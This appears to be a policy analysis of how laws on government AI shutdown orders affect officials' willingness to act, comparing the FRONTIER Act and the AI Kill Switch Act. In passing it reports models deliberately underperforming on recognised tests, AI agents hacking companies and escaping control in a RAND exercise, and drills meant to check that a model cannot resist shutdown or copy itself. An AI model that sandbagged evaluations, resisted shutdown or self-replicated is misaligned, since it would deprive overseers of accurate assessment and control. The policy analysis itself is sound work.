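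China has gone further in planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Guidelines issued that September sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. But the guidelines aren't binding, and Chinese measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues want frontier developers to commit in advance to precautions that apply when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Their proposal mainly concerns prevention and monitoring, so it too gives little detail on how officials would carry out a stop.

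### What officials chose in an exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the senior members of the National Security Council, who had to advise the President. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied from one official among 12 participants in the third exercise to a group of 11 officials in the fourth.

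At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do so. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or what else it would disrupt. They also noted that the government would need help from the companies that made and operated the systems, some of them foreign.

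The identity of the attacker mattered because the responses conflicted. An attack by China might call for military preparations against it, whereas a rogue AI would require China's help to lock down networks. But participants thought some steps were worth taking in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. Because further attacks were possible, they favoured more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. In the second half, they considered measures ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They concluded that the United States had neither a detailed plan for such a shutdown nor the means to carry one out.

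The participants' willingness to act is weak evidence of how officials would behave before a disaster. The scenario started with 26 deaths, and the theory of blame avoidance predicts that visible victims make officials more willing to intervene. The participants also weren't risking their careers and didn't have to overrule a developer who insisted that its model was safe. In a closer test of non-use, officials would decide whether to suspend a popular model when the evidence was ambiguous and there were no victims.

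## How legal design changes the readiness to act

The design of the law can change what an official risks by acting or waiting when the evidence against a popular model is ambiguous. With illustrative numbers, the blame formula implies that an official in ordinary times suspends a model only when the probability of disaster exceeds 40 per cent, while the public would want a suspension above 2.5 per cent. Most of the legal features below change a term in that formula. Nobody has measured by how much, so the recomputed thresholds indicate only the direction and rough size of the effect.

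### Graduated orders

If the law offers mild orders as well as a complete shutdown, an official who fears complaints can choose an order that will draw fewer of them. Suppose that barring certain users would avert 40 per cent of the harm, compared with 80 per cent for a shutdown, but would bring a quarter of the blame if it proved unnecessary. The official would then act when the probability of harm reached 20 per cent instead of 40.

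In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, Maldonado points out that Mythos 5 came back under a narrower restriction, with access for roughly 100 vetted American institutions. Such an order was workable for Mythos, but it might not have been enough for Fable, which anyone could use. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider further intermediate steps when they write rules on shutdown capability. One is to move operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version, so that a hospital, for example, might keep working while the newest model was offline.

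Officials may stop at the mild order when the danger calls for the severe one. With the same numbers, an official who can bar certain users would order a full suspension only above 60 per cent, because below that the extra protection isn't worth the extra blame. Between 40 and 60 per cent, adding the mild order to the law therefore weakens the response. Something similar may have happened at Davis-Besse, where the nuclear regulator dropped its draft shutdown order after the company offered measures that one official called window dressing.

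### Provisional orders that lapse

A provisional order lets an official stop a model while waiting for better evidence. Mistakes also cost less. If a week's suspension costs $200 million, ten needless one-week orders cost as much as one needless $2 billion suspension.

Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that officials are more willing to act when they can issue short-term orders. Italy, the only EU country to suspend ChatGPT in 2023, used an order that would have lapsed without ratification. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies where declaring them is easy, which also supports this idea but is a reason to expect more false alarms.

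A dangerous AI system can return to use simply because the order suspending it expires. If testing takes longer than the order lasts, or the official would rather not sign a second order, the system returns without anyone having decided that it is safe. A law can reduce this risk by requiring a written decision, before the order expires, on whether to renew it.

### Triggers that oblige

A mandatory trigger removes the choice that officials fear being blamed for. American bank regulators applied the mandatory capital rule far more consistently than their discretionary power over the same banks. But mandatory wording achieved little at the mine regulator while officials controlled the steps that triggered the duty.

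A mandatory trigger therefore needs a measurement that officials can't easily avoid making and developers can't easily manipulate. Mehta distinguishes cliff-edge triggers, which apply as soon as one measurement crosses a line, from trailing triggers, which use measurements from a recent period. A cliff-edge trigger gives a developer a reason to keep its result just below the line, and some models have also deliberately underperformed on tests they recognised as tests. A trailing trigger is harder to manipulate but slower to respond. Mehta proposes combining them, so that the trailing measure sets the normal level of safeguards and a test showing a dangerous capability can tighten them at once.

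Mehta also borrows an arrangement from bank regulation called "guided discretion". The authority publishes a reference figure and must respond to it publicly, but it makes the final decision. This seems better suited to AI than a strict duty, because nobody yet has a measure of danger reliable enough to justify stopping a model automatically. Mehta designed his scheme for models that developers use internally and would start it as a voluntary pilot, so there is no record of how it performs.

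### An independent technical finding

If an outside body has found a model dangerous, an official who suspends it can cite that finding if the danger does not appear. If this halves the blame for a false alarm, the probability of danger at which the official would act falls from 40 to 20 per cent. If the body instead found the model safe, and ignoring that finding doubled the blame for a needless suspension, the official would wait until the probability reached 80 per cent. An accurate finding therefore discourages both needless suspensions and failures to suspend dangerous models.

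It also makes the authority less dependent on the developer, as Amazon's warning did in June. Superiors would find a dated report from an outside body harder to ignore than the internal estimate of 737 MAX accident risk that never got through management review.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters. The Californian panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. The FRONTIER Act's remedy, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, is that a verifier could lose its licence if the models it had verified prove inadequately safeguarded, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This makes it risky for verifiers to stay silent,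 but it might also encourage them to refer doubtful cases just to protect themselves.

Somebody in government must then be able to assess the referrals. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the new Under Secretary for AI Security must also, among other duties, license verifiers, review every incident report and collect fees. An overloaded office may rely on the developer's opinion. The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce an odd incentive not to publish methods for technical assessments. The Secretary must prepare such an assessment before making a full finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the Secretary has published methods for one.

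The law can also divide the decision between two officials. In a grid security emergency, the President first declares the emergency, and the Secretary of Energy may then order measures to protect the grid (U.S. Department of Energy, 2018). The Secretary can cite the President's declaration if the order proves unpopular. But if each official were independently willing to act in half of cases, both would be willing in only a quarter.

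### Published reasons for not acting

Under this design, an authority that receives a formal warning must either act by a deadline or publish its reasons for not acting. In the formula, this raises *a*, the chance that anyone traces a missed emergency to the official, from one half to one. The table combines this requirement with an independent finding of danger. As before, M ÷ F is the ratio of the blame for a missed emergency to the blame for a needless suspension. The other terms keep their values for ordinary times.

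| Situation | M ÷ F | a | The official acts when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Independent finding | 10 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Published reasons | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Both | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Both, after a scandal | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Even with both features, the official is more reluctant to act than the public would want. At a 5 per cent probability of harm, a suspension costing $2 billion would avert $4 billion of expected harm, but the official would still be safer doing nothing. After a scandal, the same two features push the official's threshold for acting below the public's 2.5 per cent, so they would encourage needless suspensions.

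The support for requiring regulators to explain publicly why they didn't act is mostly theoretical. In Leaver's model of regulators who avoid complaints, the bias towards inaction disappears once outsiders learn whether decisions to do nothing were right. A published explanation doesn't show whether a decision was right, but it gives outsiders something to check against later events. The US nuclear regulator let the Davis-Besse plant keep running and wrote down its reasons a year later, too late for writing them down to influence the decision.

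Officials could respond with standard wording that explains nothing, or discourage people from sending formal warnings. The deadline should therefore be counted from the date of an outsider's warning, not from the authority's own finding. Attackers might also learn from a public explanation about a fault that the developer hasn't repaired. In that case, the authority could give its reasons to a legislative committee in confidence and publish them after the repair.

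### Conditions for lifting an order

An order that states what the developer must fix is easier to defend, because customers can see that the outage will end. It also restrains misuse, since an official who wants to punish a company can't keep adding demands. Italy gave OpenAI seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned 17 days later. The June order to Anthropic set no conditions, and Maldonado complains that the order's withdrawal left no published standard for what had satisfied the government. Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

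If officials will lift an order only once a model has safeguards that nobody can bypass, as they reportedly demanded at first in June, the developer can never comply. If they require only a repair to the one fault they know about, they may have to let a dangerous model return. The second problem could arise under the FRONTIER Act, because meeting the stated conditions ends an order even if the risk remains, and a new provisional order needs materially different facts. A newly discovered fault would probably qualify, but one that the Secretary knew about and forgot to mention might not.

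### Compensation for false alarms

The government could compensate the developer or its customers for an order that proves unnecessary. They would then have less reason to complain about a suspension, which would reduce the blame for a false alarm. Legion LegalTech, which sued over losing Fable, might have claimed compensation instead.

Neither American bill provides for compensation, and no case or study considered so far tests it for AI. Brown and Dinç found that governments with large deficits were especially slow to take over failing banks when many banks were weak, which suggests that having to pay compensation could deter an authority from acting. If an authority had to pay the full $2 billion for every suspension that later evidence failed to vindicate, and each suspension had a 20 per cent chance of vindication, it could expect to pay $1.6 billion per order. If the money came out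 of its own budget, it would probably never issue one. A fund that all frontier developers pay into would avoid this problem.

It would also be hard to decide who qualifies for compensation, because when no harm follows an order, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model was harmless or the order worked. Compensation could reward a developer for a fault it should have repaired. Paying only customers, and only when the authority doesn't confirm a provisional order, would avoid most of these disputes, though some customers of dangerous models would receive money.

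### Review after the order

If a company can appeal before an order takes effect, the dangerous system keeps running during the appeal. The mine regulator created a similar delay for itself by counting only violations that had survived any appeal. Under the Californian proposal, a shutdown would stay in force while the courts considered the company's challenge, according to Al Bayan.

Reviewing an order only after it takes effect lets the government act faster, but it also lets mistakes last longer. The review may also never happen, as with the June order, which ended before any court ruled on it. The FRONTIER Act partly substitutes for court review with a hearing where the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order. Maldonado notes that the government presented its evidence for the June order orally. But the Secretary appoints the hearing officer, so the developer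 would be arguing before the department that shut down its model.

Once a case reaches a court, the FRONTIER Act requires the court to set a timetable within 10 days. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such deadline, even though its orders also stay in force during an appeal and have no end date. Under that bill, a company with a good case could lose months of business before it won.

### Regular drills

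Officials who doubt that a shutdown would work have a good reason not to order one. Drills can remove some of that doubt. Officials can also learn from them whom to call, and companies can find out which customers can't cope without a model.

The U.S. Congress has required preparation of this kind before. An energy provision in the *FAST Act* (2015) calls for routine training for key emergency positions and drills involving the states and the oil and gas industry. For AI, the Californian plan would have independent technical bodies periodically test shutdown procedures to check that a model can't resist them or copy parts of itself to other servers. Mehta wants specialist groups to agree in advance on immediate responses, such as isolating a network or revoking access.

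A company can pass an easy drill by shutting down a test copy that no customer uses. A realistic drill interrupts a real service, so it does some of the same harm as a false alarm. Officials could limit this harm by announcing the date and stopping one region at a time, but they would then learn less about how the system behaves in an emergency.

### Objections to broad powers

Most of these features make officials readier to act, and some people think officials are already too ready. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought it significantly or moderately likely. In the formula, public fear may raise the blame for a missed emergency before any disaster has happened.

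The Cato Institute focuses mainly on state governors. Many state emergency laws define a disaster broadly enough to cover an AI incident, and they let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize property. The institute proposes that a governor should need objective findings to declare an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also bar governors from using the most sweeping powers in an AI emergency. The institute argues for setting these limits now because, in the COVID-19 pandemic, states such as Pennsylvania limited their governors' emergency powers only after the governors had used them.

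The case for fixed limits is persuasive. A 14-day limit would have required a vote on the order to Anthropic by 26 June, the day the government first eased it. But legislators also have elections to win, and may find technical evidence as hard to judge as the governor does. The Cato Institute says governors could still respond in the first hours of a crisis, but an independent body may need days to make the required objective finding. A law could resolve this by allowing a provisional order on preliminary evidence and requiring the independent finding only for an extension.

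Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the AI Kill Switch Act would work at all. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against an intrusion, and thinks misuse far more likely. He is right about intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, which was over before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. But the power may still prevent further attacks. The government may also have time to act against a model with a known fault, since such a model can stay on sale for weeks and the June order took effect within hours.

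Thierer also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. That could happen, but competition didn't stop OpenAI from continuing its tests after two security alerts. He bases his warning that regulation would let China overtake American companies on the example of drones, for which the United States required years of approvals. Those were licences needed before use, whereas an emergency power applies only once a danger appears. Still, foreign customers might avoid American models if they expected sudden shutdowns.

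His remaining objection concerns free speech. He argues that a mandatory switch over any information technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if a government abused it, and similar worries helped defeat a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010. Drafters could respond with limits like those in an earlier bill. According to *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, the bill would let the President use emergency powers over communications only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. The President would also have to notify Congress within 12 hours. The FRONTIER Act has no explicit least-restrictive rule, but the Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, which should eventually have much the same effect.

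Reason also describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a hasty reaction to a single incident. Two weeks after introducing the bill, its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, replied that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Rep. Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Later disclosures supported him, since OpenAI went on to notify more than 100 organisations. These disclosures show that the problem recurs, but not that a government order is the best remedy.

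Both sides may agree more about the need for an off switch than about who should control it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says advanced models should never go into use without a reliable off switch. Reason reports that Thierer also accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. A law could require companies to have the switch while giving officials only a narrow power to order its use.

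### The case for clear standards

Maldonado accepts that the government should be able to stop a model, but wants Congress to set the terms. Companies would receive written notice, a defined period to repair the fault, and a right of appeal. Officials would escalate only if the repair failed, unless a credible risk of catastrophic harm justified an immediate global shutdown. Without these limits, she argues, businesses will hesitate to rely on the best American models, and developers whose openness leads to a recall will disclose less. Reduced disclosure would be particularly harmful because officials often depend on developers to learn of a danger.

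She would also require officials to show that the capability in question isn't already available from open-weight or foreign models. This would prevent some pointless orders, perhaps including the one against Fable. But applied strictly, it could protect a group of equally dangerous models. If three developers sold models that could all help attackers, each could object that suspending its model alone would achieve nothing, although suspending all three might help a great deal. The test is irrelevant when the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, because the existence of other dangerous models doesn't make this one safer.

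Anthropic made a similar demand when it lost Fable. Perez reports that the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company in Anthropic's position benefits from more procedure, which gives it time and grounds for appeal, but the demand is still reasonable. A provisional order can meet most of it without waiting for the process to finish. Transparency is the difficult part, because publishing the technical facts may reveal how to exploit the fault.

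### Reducing both errors

Increasing officials' accountability equally for needless intervention and for failure to intervene when needed doesn't reduce either error, because their threshold for acting stays the same. Officials need better evidence to reduce both.

If a law changes officials' incentives without improving their evidence, they will miss fewer dangerous models only by suspending more harmless ones, or the reverse. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 10 are dangerous, and officials relying on developers' own reports would suspend six of those and 27 harmless ones. A law that only pushed officials to act sooner might raise these numbers to eight and 45. Independent testing might instead let them suspend nine dangerous models and only nine harmless ones.

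Some features reduce the damage errors cause without changing how many occur. Ten short, narrow false alarms may do less harm than one long shutdown. The table shows the features' likely effects and which of them the two bills contain.

| Feature | Missed emergencies | False alarms | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated orders | Fewer, unless officials stop at the mild step | Less costly | Yes | Yes |
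| Provisional order that lapses | Fewer, unless it lapses too soon | More, but shorter | Yes | No |
| Duty to act | Fewer | More | No | No |
| Independent finding | Fewer | Fewer | Referral by a verifier, largest developers only | No |
| Published reasons for not acting | Fewer | More | No | No |
| Conditions for lifting | Slightly fewer | Shorter | Yes | No |
| Compensation | Depends on who pays | Less costly to those affected | No | No |
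| Review after the order | Fewer | More, and slower to correct | Yes | Yes |
| Regular drills | Fewer | Less costly | No | No, but companies must be able to shut down |

### What the two bills would change

The FRONTIER Act has more of the features that limit the damage from a mistake. Its verifiers might also lower the official's threshold to about 20 per cent, if their referrals halved the blame for a false alarm. But they would cover only the largest developers, and the legal threshold for using the power is high. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require no harm. The Secretary could therefore learn that a model had escaped its developer's control but be unable to act unless the escape also showed an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

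Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials can issue an order only after an incident, which should make the order easier to justify. If the incident raised the chance of vindication from 20 to 60 per cent, the threshold for acting to prevent further harm would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. But an order with no end date would alarm customers more than one with an end date. If that doubled the blame for a needless order, the threshold would return to 40 per cent. An expiry date and stated conditions for lifting the order would therefore protect companies and make officials more willing to act.

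Congress could still change both bills. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but the bill text was still unpublished a week later. If the text keeps that provision, California could keep the disclosure rules that its officials would need to decide when to order a shutdown.

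Neither bill would make the Secretary explain a decision not to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that asks for an order to be lifted gets a written answer within 14 days, but a verifier that warns of an imminent catastrophe has no right to an answer. State attorneys general could ask to receive such warnings, which might make them harder to ignore. But the Secretary's twice-yearly reports to Congress need only cover how the power was used, and the verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Giving verifiers the same written answer within 14 days, with a copy to the congressional committees, would fill most of this gap with little added burden.
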